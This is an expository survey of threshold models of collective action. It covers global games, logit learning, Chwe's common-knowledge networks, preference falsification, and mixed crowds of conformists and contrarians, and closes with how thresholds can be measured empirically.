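A third way to select an equilibrium is to make the players slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose two friends are considering a new app. Using it alone is worth θ, which may be negative, and the other friend's use adds 1. If both know θ exactly and it lies between −1 and 0, both using the app and neither using it are equilibria.

Suppose each friend sees θ with a tiny private error. Someone who sees a value above 0 adopts whatever the other does. Someone who sees a value just below 0 thinks there is about a ½ chance that the other saw a higher value and adopted, so adopting is worth about ½ and this person adopts too. The same argument applies to successively lower values down to −½, where the expected gain is zero. A similar argument for staying out starts at −1, below which nobody adopts, and works upward to −½. However small the error, only one equilibrium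 remains: each friend adopts when the value they see is above −½.

Games of this kind are called *global games*. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that global games with two players and two actions lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The method also agrees with Pęski's criterion in his example. A member of the middle group who is on the point of joining considers every share of the others in the group equally likely to join. They therefore expect total participation to be halfway between 30 and 70 percent, and join if their threshold is below one half.

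Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2021), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, apply global games to networks. A player who joins gets v_i + θ + φm, where v_i is a private value, θ is a common value that each player observes with some error, φ is the gain from each participating neighbour, and m is the number of participating neighbours. A player who stays out gets 0. As the errors vanish, the players divide into *coordination sets*, connected groups whose members all start joining at the same value of θ.

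To see who belongs together, set every v_i to 0 and φ to 1, so that everybody has an absolute threshold of −θ. Consider a group whose members are all just on the point of joining. For each link inside the group, the chance that one end gives to the other's joining and the chance that the other gives in return add up to 1. Each link to a group that has already joined is worth a full 1 to the member who has it. The average support per member is therefore

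(links inside the group + links to groups that joined earlier) / members.

The first coordination set is the group with the highest value of this ratio, the second is the group with the highest value among the remaining players, and so on. Leister and colleagues call the resulting quantity *social connectedness*.

Suppose four people who are all friends with one another have one link to a triangle of three other friends. The four have six links among them, so their ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. The triangle has three links of its own plus the one to the four, so its ratio is 4/3, or about 1.33. The four join if the common threshold is at most 1.5, and the triangle joins if the threshold is at most 4/3.

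| Common threshold | Least equilibrium | Selected by small uncertainty | Greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1.33 | Nobody | Everybody | Everybody |
| 1.33 to 1.5 | Nobody | The four friends | Everybody |
| 1.5 to 2 | Nobody | Nobody | Everybody |
| 2 to 3 | Nobody | Nobody | The four friends |

In the second row, the selected equilibrium is neither the least nor the greatest, a possibility that Leister and colleagues emphasise. As θ rises, people join in batches, whereas activity grows smoothly in a game where players choose how much to do.

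The table also shows that a threshold does not fully summarise a player's preferences. Players with thresholds of 1.2 and 1.8 behave identically when they can see what their neighbours do, since both need two participants. With small uncertainty, everybody joins if the threshold is 1.2 and nobody does if it is 1.8, because it now matters how much a player loses by joining when too few others do.

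Leister and colleagues show that a small shock to one member's private value shifts the joining point of everyone in that member's coordination set equally and has no effect on anyone outside it. Adding a link between two sets can help the more reluctant set without affecting the more eager one. In the example, the link between the groups raises the triangle's ratio from 1 to 1.33, while the four friends stay at 1.5. If players all have the same private value and care instead about the share of their neighbours who join, either everybody joins or nobody does, on any network.

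This method assumes that players reason about one another's reasoning without limit and move at the same time. Xue analyses an investment game in which two investors each get θ if both invest, while a lone investor gets θ − z. With tiny private errors and simultaneous moves, they invest only if θ is above about z/2, so they miss opportunities that would benefit both. If they have two periods and cannot take an investment back, both invest for almost all positive θ as the errors vanish. One player can then lead and the other follow, which replaces the risk-dominant outcome with the greatest equilibrium.

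### Occasional mistakes

The last approach keeps Granovetter's short-sighted players but lets them make mistakes and considers their choices over a very long time. One randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders whether to join, using the *logit* rule from Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. The player joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is now the player's net benefit from joining and β measures how closely players follow their interests.

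When the game has a potential Φ, play keeps moving between patterns, and the share of time it spends in each one in the long run is proportional to e^(βΦ). This is because, if one player's switch turns pattern x into pattern y, the chance of moving from x to y divided by the chance of moving back equals e^(βΦ(y))/e^(βΦ(x)), so moves in the two directions balance. Patterns with a higher potential therefore occur more often, and as β grows, play spends almost all its time in the pattern with the highest potential.

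In the stag hunt, the potential is 0 when both hunt hares, −3 when only one hunts the stag, and −2 when both do. With β = 0.5, the hunters spend about 55 percent of the time both hunting hares, 20 percent both hunting the stag, and 25 percent mismatched. With β = 2.5, they both hunt hares more than 99 percent of the time. The risk-dominant equilibrium is thus a sharp prediction only for players who rarely err. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) starts from this limitation and studies stag hunts on networks where players' rationality stays bounded.

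Pęski proved in 2010 that if everyone has the same threshold, the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant one on every network. The network affects only how quickly it is reached. In *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, Neary and Newton (2017) study players with different preferences who follow the logit rule. They identify a class of networks on which, if the network is large enough, a mixture of people who favour each action nearly always leads to a mixture of behaviour, however weak their preferences are.

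Their explanation relies on groups that the potential makes autonomous. The keen pair K1 and K2 in the earlier example from Deligkas and colleagues' game behave like such a group, since the potential is highest when only those two join. Over a long period of play with few mistakes, the six players would therefore spend most of their time divided, with only K1 and K2 joining.

The weakness of this approach is that the predicted equilibrium can take extremely long to reach. Suppose that 100 people all watch one another and all have a threshold of 40 others. Everybody joining has the higher potential, but if nobody has joined at first, about 40 people must join by mistake at nearly the same time to get there. If each person makes a mistake 5 percent of the time, the chance of this in any one period is less than one in 10^25. On a line where people watch only their two neighbours, two adjacent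 mistakes can be enough to start the spread. Predictions based on rare mistakes are therefore more believable for conventions that last for years among people with local ties, such as keeping a neat front yard, than for a riot that is over in an evening.

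## What players know about one another

The people in Granovetter's square can see how many others are rioting before they decide. People planning a strike or an uprising often have to commit at the same moment, so they have to rely on what they know about one another's thresholds.

In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999), each person has a private threshold. People tell their network neighbours their thresholds, and then everyone decides simultaneously whether to join. Each person also knows which of their neighbours talk to one another. The network carries only information, because a threshold counts participants in the whole group. Chwe assumes that people join only if they are certain that enough others will. If several equilibria remain, he selects the one with the most participants.

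Suppose that three people each need one other to join. (Chwe includes the person deciding, so he calls this a threshold of 2.)

| Who hears from whom | Who joins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 hear from each other, and 3 hears from 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 hear from each other, and 3 hears from both | Everybody |
| 3 hears from 1 and 2, who hear from nobody | Nobody |

In the first row, person 3 knows that person 2 is willing but knows nothing about person 1. If person 1 were unwilling, person 2 would stay out, so person 3 cannot be certain that either will take part. In the last row, person 3 knows everybody's threshold, but that doesn't help, because persons 1 and 2 know only their own thresholds, and person 3 knows this.

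### The square and the kite

Chwe's best-known example has four people, each of whom will act only if at least two others do. In the "square", 1 talks with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, so each person talks with two neighbours.

1. Persons 2 and 4 each need two others, as I do. If the three of us joined, we would all be satisfied.
2. I don't know the threshold of person 3, who might never join.
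3. In that case person 2, who talks to person 3, would have to rely on me and person 4. But person 2 doesn't know person 4's threshold, and so would stay out.
4. I therefore cannot be certain of person 2, and the same goes for person 4. I stay out.

Everyone in the square is in the same position, so nobody joins, although each knows of three people willing to act together.

The "kite" also has four links, but person 1 talks to person 3 instead of person 4. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and person 4 talks only to person 3. Person 1 knows that persons 2 and 3 each need two others to join, and that they know each other's thresholds and person 1's. Persons 2 and 3 can reason in the same way, so all three join. Person 4 knows only that person 3 is willing. As far as person 4 can tell, person 1 or 2 might never join, and then person 3 would stay out, so person 4 stays out.

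The triangle's members have *common knowledge* of their thresholds. The Bactra Review's *Individual Strategy and Social Structure* defines a fact as common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

If the four people could only watch one another, as in Granovetter's model, nobody would join in either network, because nobody would go first. Talking can therefore get people to join when watching alone would not. If the other three did join, person 4 would see them and join too.

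The failure in the square depends heavily on people demanding certainty before they join. Suppose each person has a 95 percent chance of being willing and otherwise never joins, and that willing people join if both their neighbours are willing. When person 1 joins, persons 2 and 4 both join if person 3 is willing, and neither joins otherwise. Joining therefore succeeds 95 percent of the time and is worthwhile unless the loss from failure is more than 19 times the gain from success, so Chwe's prediction fits an armed revolt better than trying out a new app.

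A public event can create common knowledge without any network. Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, discusses a prison at Stateville, Illinois, where the cells surround a central guard tower. Joseph Ragen, its warden from 1936 to 1961, pointed out that every prisoner could see the guard in the tower and tell when his back was turned, so Ragen posted guards elsewhere too. If the tower guard fell asleep, each prisoner would know that the others could see it. In an experiment reported by Thomas (2014), more participants attempted risky coordination when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger informed them both or when each partner learned the payoffs separately.

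### Friends who know one another

Close friends might matter more than acquaintances in collective action. Granovetter had argued in 1973 that weak ties spread information more widely. But the sociologist Doug McAdam found that volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi were more likely to take part if they had a strong tie to another potential participant, while weak ties made no difference. McAdam attributed this to close friends having more influence. Chwe argues that strong ties can be better even if they only carry information, because close friends tend to know one another's friends and so can form common knowledge.

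The evidence is inconclusive. When McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen also accounted for membership in organisations, the effect of strong ties disappeared. Chwe replies that membership and strong ties may both indicate that a person belongs to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. He suggests that surveys of protesters should ask whether their participating friends knew one another. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, link success in tasks that require common knowledge to how many of a person's contacts know one another and how often that person lies on the shortest path between other people.

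In Chwe's simulations, information travels one link further each period. If everyone needs *k* others to join too, a person joins by period *t* exactly when they belong to a group of *k* + 1 people who are all within *t* links of one another. In the square, everyone is within two links of everyone else, so all four join in the second period.

To compare strong and weak ties, he scattered people over an area and varied how often they chose contacts from their three nearest neighbours rather than at random. Nearby contacts worked better when thresholds were low, and random contacts when they were high. The condition above explains this, because a low threshold requires only a small group, which close friends already form, while a high threshold requires a large group, and random links bring many people within a few steps of one another.

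In another simulation, 30 people had thresholds from 0 to 14, with two people at each value, and each had two randomly chosen contacts. Those who joined early mostly had low thresholds, but those who joined late did not necessarily have high ones. Network position mattered much more for people with low thresholds. Someone who needs one other person may have a suitable contact at once or wait a long time for one, whereas someone who needs 14 has to wait for news from much of the network, whatever their position.

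### When nobody answers back

Chwe also uses his model to question how fragile collective action is. He represents Granovetter's process as a line of people who hear from those before them but never reply. Suppose again that there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 14, but that the two instigators are replaced with people who will join only if one other person does. The first person on the line now hears from nobody and stays out, so nobody else can be certain that anyone will join, and the revolt collapses.

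If people can talk in both directions, two neighbours who will each join only if one other person does can start together. Chwe concludes that the outcome's sensitivity to the thresholds of the first few people depends heavily on the assumption that communication never goes both ways.

The same reasoning applies to the gapped crowd, where participation stops at one rioter because two people each need two others to join. If these two and the instigator know one another's thresholds, each of the two can count on the instigator and on the other. Both then join, and the person with threshold 3 can follow. This requires the right three people to know one another, so Granovetter's result remains a reasonable description of a crowd of strangers.

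### A network for any group

Chwe (2000) asks in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* which networks have just enough links for everyone to join. These networks arrange people in stages, from initial to late adopters. The links give people common knowledge within their own stage and inform them about earlier stages. A network in which people talk mainly to those nearby can work better than a more spread-out one with far more links. Dispersing people who are strongly inclined to join also helps, but only up to a point.

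De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, points out that many different networks can satisfy these requirements for the same group, so people may not know which to use. He looks for a network that works whoever is in the group. In his model, each person is usually available to act but occasionally is not, and a link tells the receiver whether the sender is available. Anyone who acts with too few others suffers a large loss.

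A person's place in such a network can make them more cautious than their threshold implies. Suppose three people hear only from one another, and each will act only if two others do. A fourth person will act if one other does. Hearing that one of the three is available is not enough for the fourth, because each of the three will act only if the other two are also available. The fourth has to hear from all three, and so behaves like someone with a threshold of 3.

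De Jaegher's solution, a *core-periphery network*, uses this effect. If the most cautious person needs *k* others, any *k* + 1 people can form a core, and each core member informs everyone else, inside and outside the core. For *n* people this takes (*k* + 1)(*n* − 1) one-way links, compared with *n*(*n* − 1) if everyone informs everyone. With ten people and *k* = 4, the numbers are 45 and 90.

The conditions are that everyone needs at least one other person, that everyone would act if all the others did, and that people know the group's size and highest threshold, though not necessarily one another's thresholds. Many groups could manage with fewer links, and if the most cautious person needs everybody, the core is the whole group and does not reduce the number of links. A large core is also vulnerable to absences. If each person is unavailable 2 percent of the time, a core of five is complete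 only about 90 percent of the time. When a member is missing, people who know only the highest threshold cannot be sure that the rest will act.

In De Jaegher's model, players learn through links who is available, because a promise to act would not be credible. A player may gain from persuading others to act even without planning to do so, a point De Jaegher credits to the game theorist Robert Aumann. The same doubt applies to Chwe's assumption that people report their thresholds truthfully. Someone who would never join a revolt but would benefit if it succeeded has a reason to claim to be willing.

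### When more information does not help

In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) study people who each receive a private signal about whether conditions are favourable, then learn the signals of everyone within *r* links before deciding whether to join. A person benefits from joining only if conditions are favourable and all their neighbours join. As *r* grows, everyone becomes almost certain whether conditions are favourable. People on a two-dimensional grid can then coordinate on joining when they are, but if joining requires enough confidence, nobody on a line joins, however large *r* is.

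With *r* = 10, a person on the line sees 21 signals, and the neighbour on the right sees 20 of these and one new one. Suppose that signals are correct 70 percent of the time, that joining requires 90 percent confidence, and that people plan to join if they see at least 15 favourable signals. A person might see exactly 15, including the leftmost signal, which the neighbour on the right cannot see. The neighbour then has 14 plus the new signal, which is unfavourable at least 30 percent of the time, so the person is not confident enough to join. This gives other people a reason to stay out too, and so on along the line until nobody joins.

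On the grid, a person with *r* = 10 sees 221 signals, and 21 of a neighbour's signals are new to that person. The number of new signals grows with *r*, and the share of them that is favourable becomes predictable. People can then be confident about what their neighbours have seen, even at the margin.

### Knowing only how many neighbours one has

In a large network, people may know their own contacts but not their contacts' contacts. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) builds this partial knowledge into a general framework, and co-authors Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv applied the approach to the spread of behaviour in 2007. In the simplest version, people know how many contacts they have and how that number is distributed across the population.

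Let x be the probability that a neighbour joins. As in Watts's calculation, a link leads to someone with k neighbours with probability k p_k/z, where p_k is the share of such people and z is the average number of neighbours. In equilibrium,

x = Σ (k p_k/z) s_k(x),

where s_k(x) is the share of people with k neighbours who join when they expect each neighbour to join with probability x. This is the same kind of condition as F(r) = r.

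Suppose that half the population has two friends and the other half has six, so a given friend has six friends with probability 0.75. Someone who joins gets 1 for each friend who joins, minus 1.8. If each friend joins with probability x, someone with six friends expects 6x − 1.8 from joining, and so joins if x is at least 0.3. Someone with two friends joins if x is at least 0.9. In the three equilibria, either nobody joins (x = 0), only the people with six friends join (x = 0.75), or everybody joins (x = 1).

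Solving one equation with one unknown replaces searching over all patterns of participation, and the equation shows directly how changes in the network affect the equilibria. The middle equilibrium exists when at least one person in eight, but fewer than three in four, have six friends. Sundararajan (2005), in *Local network effects and network structure*, proves for a broad class of such games that the symmetric equilibria can be ranked by x, with everyone better off when x is higher, and that only the one with the highest x is coalition-proof. His proof requires everyone to hold the same, independent beliefs about each neighbour, which is doubtful where friends resemble one another.

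A more basic objection is that people may change their minds once they see what their friends have done. In the middle equilibrium, people with two friends stay out because they expect only 1.5 friends to join. But 56 percent of them see both friends join, and would then gain 0.2 by joining too. If they can still do so, total participation rises from 50 to about 78 percent. The equilibrium therefore suits a decision that people make in advance and cannot easily revise. *Fuzzy Conventions* avoids this problem by assuming that players know one another's preferences, so nobody in equilibrium wants to change after seeing what others do.

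### Hidden actions and hidden preferences

Granovetter recognised that people may misjudge how many others have joined. He says the model is unchanged if everyone errs by the same amount. The method does stay the same, but the outcome can be very different. In the uniform crowd, if everyone sees one rioter fewer than there are, the person with threshold 1 sees nobody and the riot ends with the instigator. People may also be unable to make fine distinctions. Someone with a threshold of 17 percent who cannot tell 15 percent from 20 will in practice act at 15.

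People may also hide what they have done. Granovetter uses the sociologist Robert Merton's term *pluralistic ignorance* for a case in which women hide their use of birth control because they fear being known as one of only a few users. Enough women may already use it to meet many others' thresholds without the others knowing. Participation in the lumpy crowd normally reaches 60 percent, but it would stop at 10 percent if half the participants hid what they did, because the next group needs to see 10 percent and would see only 5. Granovetter thought the model could help policymakers here by showing that the obstacle is secrecy rather than reluctance.

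In articles published in 1989 and 1991, the economist Timur Kuran explained unforeseen revolutions by *preference falsification*, in which people publicly express views they do not privately hold. Opposing a regime becomes safer as public opposition grows, so each citizen has a threshold for joining the opposition, and those who have not reached their thresholds look like supporters. A country with the thresholds of the gapped crowd would have one open dissident and seem stable. If one of the two people with threshold 2 became slightly angrier, lowering that person's threshold to 1, the whole population would turn against the regime. Nobody could have foreseen this, because that person had behaved like everyone else until then.

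The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the East German protests of 1989 somewhat differently. In her model, citizens have each had bad experiences with the government but do not know how common such experiences are. They learn about the regime as well as about one another from the protests, so their thresholds can fall as the protests continue.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that preference falsification can be diagnosed only after an uprising, because beforehand a nation of people who hide their opposition looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. He adds that Kuran offers no explanation of why Nazi Germany had no successful internal uprising, since the concept cannot show whether people were hiding their views or believed in the regime. This is a serious problem for explaining particular revolutions, but less so for the claim that revolutions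 are hard to predict, since they are hard to predict precisely because the two nations look the same. Confidential surveys can reveal some private views in advance, and experiments on beliefs about protest turnout test part of the mechanism directly.

Slee also doubts that large protests are safer. A government can ignore a small demonstration but may feel forced to crush a big one. He notes that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered. He suggests that people may join large protests because they matter more. Each person would still have a threshold, so the objection challenges Kuran's and Lohmann's explanation of thresholds more than the idea that people have them. It would be a bigger problem for that idea if people joined a growing protest and then left when they expected a crackdown, like Granovetter's cautious rioter.

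## Players who join only while few others have

Some people join only when enough others have, but not too many. Granovetter's example is a diner in an unfamiliar town, choosing a restaurant at seven on a Saturday evening. A nearly empty place is a bad sign, and a packed one means too long a wait. The diner's net benefit from eating there therefore becomes positive at one number of customers and negative again at a higher one. The same is true of his cautious rioter, who leaves once the riot grows too large. Granovetter found it hard to think of realistic cases in which net benefit crosses zero more than twice.

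He warned that the recursion still works for such people but need not lead to an equilibrium. Suppose 20 regulars always eat at a restaurant, and 80 other people come if they expect between 10 and 60 others. If those 80 go by the previous evening's attendance, 20 people come on the first evening, 100 on the second, 20 on the third, and so on forever. The game does have an equilibrium with 61 diners, because each occasional diner inside sees 60 others and is willing to stay, while anyone outside would be joining 61, which is too many. If people arrived one at a time and could see how many were inside, the restaurant would fill to 61 and stop there.

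Granovetter suggested that if participation keeps oscillating while costs and benefits seem stable, some people's net benefit probably crosses zero more than once as more people join. Oscillation is weak evidence of this, since two people who start with different actions and copy each other at the same moment also swap actions for ever. He and Roland Soong extended the model to people who dislike crowds in a 1986 article on consumer demand and a 1988 article on restaurants and segregation. More recently, Alipour, Dokshin and colleagues, in *Enough but not too many*, gave each person a lower and an upper threshold, because people in many settings seem to abandon a behaviour when too many of their close contacts adopt it.

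### When everyone avoids the crowd

An anti-coordinating player, or contrarian, has only an upper threshold and joins only while participation is below it. We can call this the player's *limit*, to distinguish it from the threshold of a copier, who joins once enough others have. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) illustrates both types with a new vaccine. Some people get vaccinated only while coverage is low, because too few others are immune, and others wait until many people have had it and it seems safe. Field experiments on protest have also found people who stay home when they expect others to turn out.

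Contrarians on an undirected network have a potential, just as copiers do. If we reverse the signs in Pęski's payoff, joining pays g_i t_i minus the sum of g_ij a_j, where t_i is now the limit, and staying out pays 0. The potential is the earlier one with its sign changed:

Ψ = Σ g_i t_i a_i − ½ Σ g_ij a_i a_j.

When a player switches, Ψ changes by exactly what that player gains. This can be checked in the same way as for copiers, and Vanelli proved it for any limits. The pattern with the highest potential is therefore again an equilibrium.

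The equilibria no longer form an ordered set, however. If two linked contrarians each want to do the opposite of the other, there are two equilibria, one for each player joining alone. Neither set of joiners contains the other, so there is no least or greatest equilibrium.

One-way links can rule out an equilibrium. Suppose Ann wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Cara, and Cara from Ann. With only two actions, at least two of the three must do the same thing, so someone always wants to switch. If each wanted to match rather than differ, all three joining would be an equilibrium.

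Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that networks made up wholly of copiers or wholly of contrarians almost surely reach an equilibrium, whatever the thresholds and the shape of the network. The result holds whether players move one at a time or sometimes move together, but it needs links that run both ways, as Ann's circle shows. For play to go on for ever, there must therefore be something besides an irregular network and differences between people, such as a mixture of the two types or people who imitate others.

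### The contrarian crowd on a graph

Let G(r) be the share of people whose limit is above r. In a large crowd with a smooth distribution of limits, the equilibrium is where the share who join, r, equals G(r). G falls as r rises, so there is only one equilibrium. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, half the crowd joins.

In a small crowd, we can order people from the highest limit to the lowest and let them join one at a time until the next person would find too many others there. Vanelli's example has 19 people, so each watches 18 others. Nine people have limits of at least 50 percent, and the next highest limit is 35 percent. The first nine join, because the ninth sees eight others and would accept at least nine. The tenth would find nine others there but accept only 6.3, so that person stays out.

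All equilibria have nearly the same number of joiners, but the joiners may be different people. Suppose 19 people each have a limit of 50 percent and are content with either action when exactly at it. Then any nine or any ten of them can be the joiners, which gives 184,756 equilibria. A crowd of 19 copiers can have at most 20 equilibria. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) reports that games on networks also typically have fewer equilibria among copiers than among contrarians.

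A crowd may not settle at equilibrium even when there is only one. Suppose limits are spread evenly between 25 and 75 percent, so the equilibrium is 50 percent, and everybody responds at once to the last period's participation. Starting from 49 percent, participation goes to 52, 46, 58, 34, 82 and 0, then alternates between 100 and 0. The slope of G is −2, so each step doubles the distance from equilibrium and reverses its direction until participation hits 0 or 100 percent. If the limits were spread evenly over a range extending below 0 and above 100 percent, some people would always join and some never would. The slope would then be shallower than −1, and the swings would die out.

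### A copier meets a contrarian

Two sisters each decide whether to wear a hat. The younger wants to match the elder, and the elder wants to be different. If neither wears one, the elder puts hers on, the younger copies her, the elder takes hers off, and the younger copies her again. They are then back where they started, and no combination of choices satisfies them both. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*.

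If each sister gets 1 when she has her way and 0 otherwise, each of the four steps in the cycle gains the mover 1. A potential would then have to rise by 4 over the cycle and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. Other people in the network do not change this total, because whatever they add to a sister's gain when she puts the hat on, they subtract when she takes it off. One link between a copier and a contrarian is therefore enough to rule out a potential.

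People can want to match their friends and differ from their rivals without causing the same problem. Adam and colleagues allow some links to have negative weights, meaning that the two people at either end both want to differ. Simultaneous play still ends in an equilibrium or a cycle of two patterns, because the two people on each link, unlike the sisters, want the same thing from it.

### Which mixed crowds have an equilibrium

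In a large crowd with a share α of copiers, participation r is an equilibrium when

r = αF(r) + (1 − α)G(r),

where F is the distribution of the copiers' thresholds and G is defined as before for the contrarians. The right-hand side can rise and fall, so an equilibrium no longer follows from the argument that more participation never leads to less. But if F and G are continuous, the curve must still meet the diagonal, as in Simon's argument about election forecasts.

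Finite crowds are harder, because participants see one person fewer than outsiders do. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019), in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, found the exact condition on the two distributions. Stated in numbers of people, with C for the number of copiers whose thresholds are at most k − 1, an equilibrium with k participants exists exactly when:

- no copier has a threshold strictly between k − 1 and k;
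- k is at least C plus the number of contrarians with limits above k;
- k is at most C plus the number of contrarians with limits of k − 1 or more.

Suppose exactly k people have joined. A copier with a threshold between k − 1 and k can't be content, because if they have joined they see only k − 1 others, which is too few, and if they haven't they see k, which is enough. A contrarian with a limit in the same range is content either way, so any number of them can join to help bring the total to k. A crowd of n people has only n + 1 values of k to check, from 0 to n.

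Suppose six people each have a threshold or limit of half the others, which is 2.5 people.

| Number joining | Number who want to join: 3 copiers, 3 contrarians | Number who want to join: 4 copiers, 2 contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Some copier is always dissatisfied | Some copier is always dissatisfied |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 4 |

The crowd with four copiers has two equilibria, one where only the two contrarians join and one where only the four copiers do. The evenly divided crowd has no equilibrium. Once its contrarians have joined, the copiers follow and the contrarians leave, but the three remaining copiers each see only two others taking part, so they leave too.

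Adding a fourth contrarian to this crowd creates equilibria. Everyone now watches six others and has a threshold or limit of three. If the three copiers and one contrarian join, each of them sees three others joining and is content. Vanelli and colleagues show that when everyone's threshold or limit is one half, an equilibrium is missing only if the number of people is even and copiers are not in the majority. The result depends on ties, so it matters more for small groups than for crowds of thousands.

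Contrarians can also start a cascade. Suppose 85 copiers have a threshold of 10 percent, 15 contrarians have a limit of 50 percent, and nobody has joined. The contrarians join, the copiers follow, and the contrarians leave. The 85 copiers are now doing something none of them would have started. If the copiers' threshold were 90 percent and everyone had joined, the contrarians' departure would make the copiers leave too. *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents* (2019) describes cascades of both kinds and concludes that a fairly small proportion of anti-conformists can be used to manipulate a society of conformists.

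### Mixtures on networks

On a network, an equilibrium must exist if enough of each copier's neighbours are also copiers. Vanelli's thesis states this condition using Morris's idea of cohesion. Let q be the highest threshold among the copiers. If at least a share q of every copier's neighbours are copiers, all the copiers can join and none will want to leave, whatever the contrarians do. The contrarians then play against copiers who never change, so their game has a potential and therefore an equilibrium. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since equilibria exist in the crowd of seven, where only a third of each copier's neighbours are copiers.

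Vanelli also works out the case of a single contrarian when everybody's threshold or limit is one half. An equilibrium exists exactly when at most half of the contrarian's friends have no other friends. These friends always copy the contrarian, so if they are the majority, the contrarian can never differ from most of its friends. If the contrarian has five friends, an equilibrium exists when two of them have no other friends, but not when three do.

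*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) extends the cohesion result to networks with one-way influence. An equilibrium exists if the copiers are cohesive enough and the links among the remaining players run both ways. If the copiers also cannot split into groups that settle on different actions, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium from any starting point.

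These conditions are demanding, but an equilibrium often exists without them. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012) reports simulations of conformists and rebels on a grid of 1,681 players. Most cases had an equilibrium, and best responses usually reached one within 500 steps.

### Why swings shrink in large crowds

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) studied whether mixed crowds still fluctuate endlessly as they grow. In their example, 40 percent of people are contrarians with a limit of 88.5 percent, 10 percent are copiers with a threshold of 89 percent, and the other copiers have thresholds of about 60 percent or less. They simulated crowds of 30 to 3,840 people 100 times each, with one randomly chosen person reconsidering at a time. The gap between the highest and lowest participation narrowed as the crowd grew and eventually closed.

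The condition for finite crowds helps explain this. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi measure participation by others as a share of the whole crowd, so in a crowd of 30 the limit is 26.55 people and the highest threshold is 26.7, with no whole number between them. When 27 people join, the reluctant copiers are never content, and participation can swing between 24 and 30. In a crowd of 240, the limit is 212.4 and the highest threshold is 213.6, so 213 people can join in equilibrium, with just enough contrarians staying out.

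They prove that in any such mixture with distinct thresholds, the swings, as a share of the crowd, almost surely shrink to zero as the population grows. In *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) obtain the same result when some people imitate whoever is currently earning the most. One of their examples is a registration period for free flu shots, in which people can enrol, cancel and enrol again.

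Both results assume that everyone responds to the whole population and that people reconsider one at a time. Flu-shot registration fits the second assumption fairly well if reminders go out on different days. If everyone reconsiders at once, a larger population does not make attendance steadier. The restaurant whose contrarians have limits between 25 and 75 percent would still alternate between empty and full, whether there were a hundred of them or a million.

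## Measuring thresholds and testing the model

The theory predicts what a crowd will do from each person's threshold. Researchers studying a real crowd usually have to infer the thresholds, because they can see who joined and when, but not how many others each person needed to see join first.

### What the order of joining reveals

Granovetter compares a threshold to a demand schedule, an economist's list of how much of a good a person would buy at every possible price. Both are dispositions, and most of a demand schedule is never observed because most of the prices never occur. Economists don't need to observe whole schedules because they can infer a lot from consumers' characteristics and total sales, and because they mainly need to know how far prices will move when conditions change. Granovetter thought the same approach would work for thresholds.

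Granovetter suggested measuring each person's threshold by the number of people who had acted before them. In a village taking up birth control, the tenth woman to adopt it would have a threshold of nine. He called this tautological, since thresholds taken from the order of adoption necessarily reproduce that order. But a researcher could then relate these thresholds to women's attitudes and social positions, and use the results to predict thresholds in villages that birth control had not yet reached.

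The index can be wrong even when people follow their thresholds exactly. In the lumpy crowd, the people with a threshold of 25 percent start joining only once participation has reached 30 percent. If the crowd has 100 people and they join one at a time, the index gives this group thresholds from 30 to 59. For the people who never join, the record shows only that they need more than 60 others.

If the exact order in which people joined is recorded, the index gives them thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, as in the uniform crowd, even if nobody paid attention to anybody else. In the umbrella example, which Granovetter took from the sociologist Max Weber, suppose that 100 people respond only to the rain, some faster than others. The index implies that if the second person had stayed at home, only one umbrella would have gone up, when in fact 99 would have. To tell influence from a common cause,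 a researcher has to change how many others take part, or people's beliefs about that number, while keeping the common cause (here, the rain) the same.

Granovetter also said that his model would be uninteresting, and "in effect, falsified", if all or most people had thresholds of 0 or 100 percent, because their behaviour would then not depend on anyone else's. The share of people with thresholds between these extremes is therefore one of the first things to measure.

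### Predicting adoption in Korean villages

David Dozier tried out the index in a 1977 doctoral thesis at Stanford, which Granovetter summarises. Dozier knew the month in which each woman in 23 rural Korean villages first practised family planning, if she did so between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 of the villages to estimate equations linking women's thresholds to their characteristics. He used these equations to predict the thresholds of women in the other five villages, and ran the recursion to predict how many would adopt. For comparison, he predicted adoption by ordinary regression, without thresholds.

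When the equations explained less than half of the variance in observed thresholds, the threshold method did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained slightly more than half, its accuracy rose sharply, to nearly 100 percent for many predictions.

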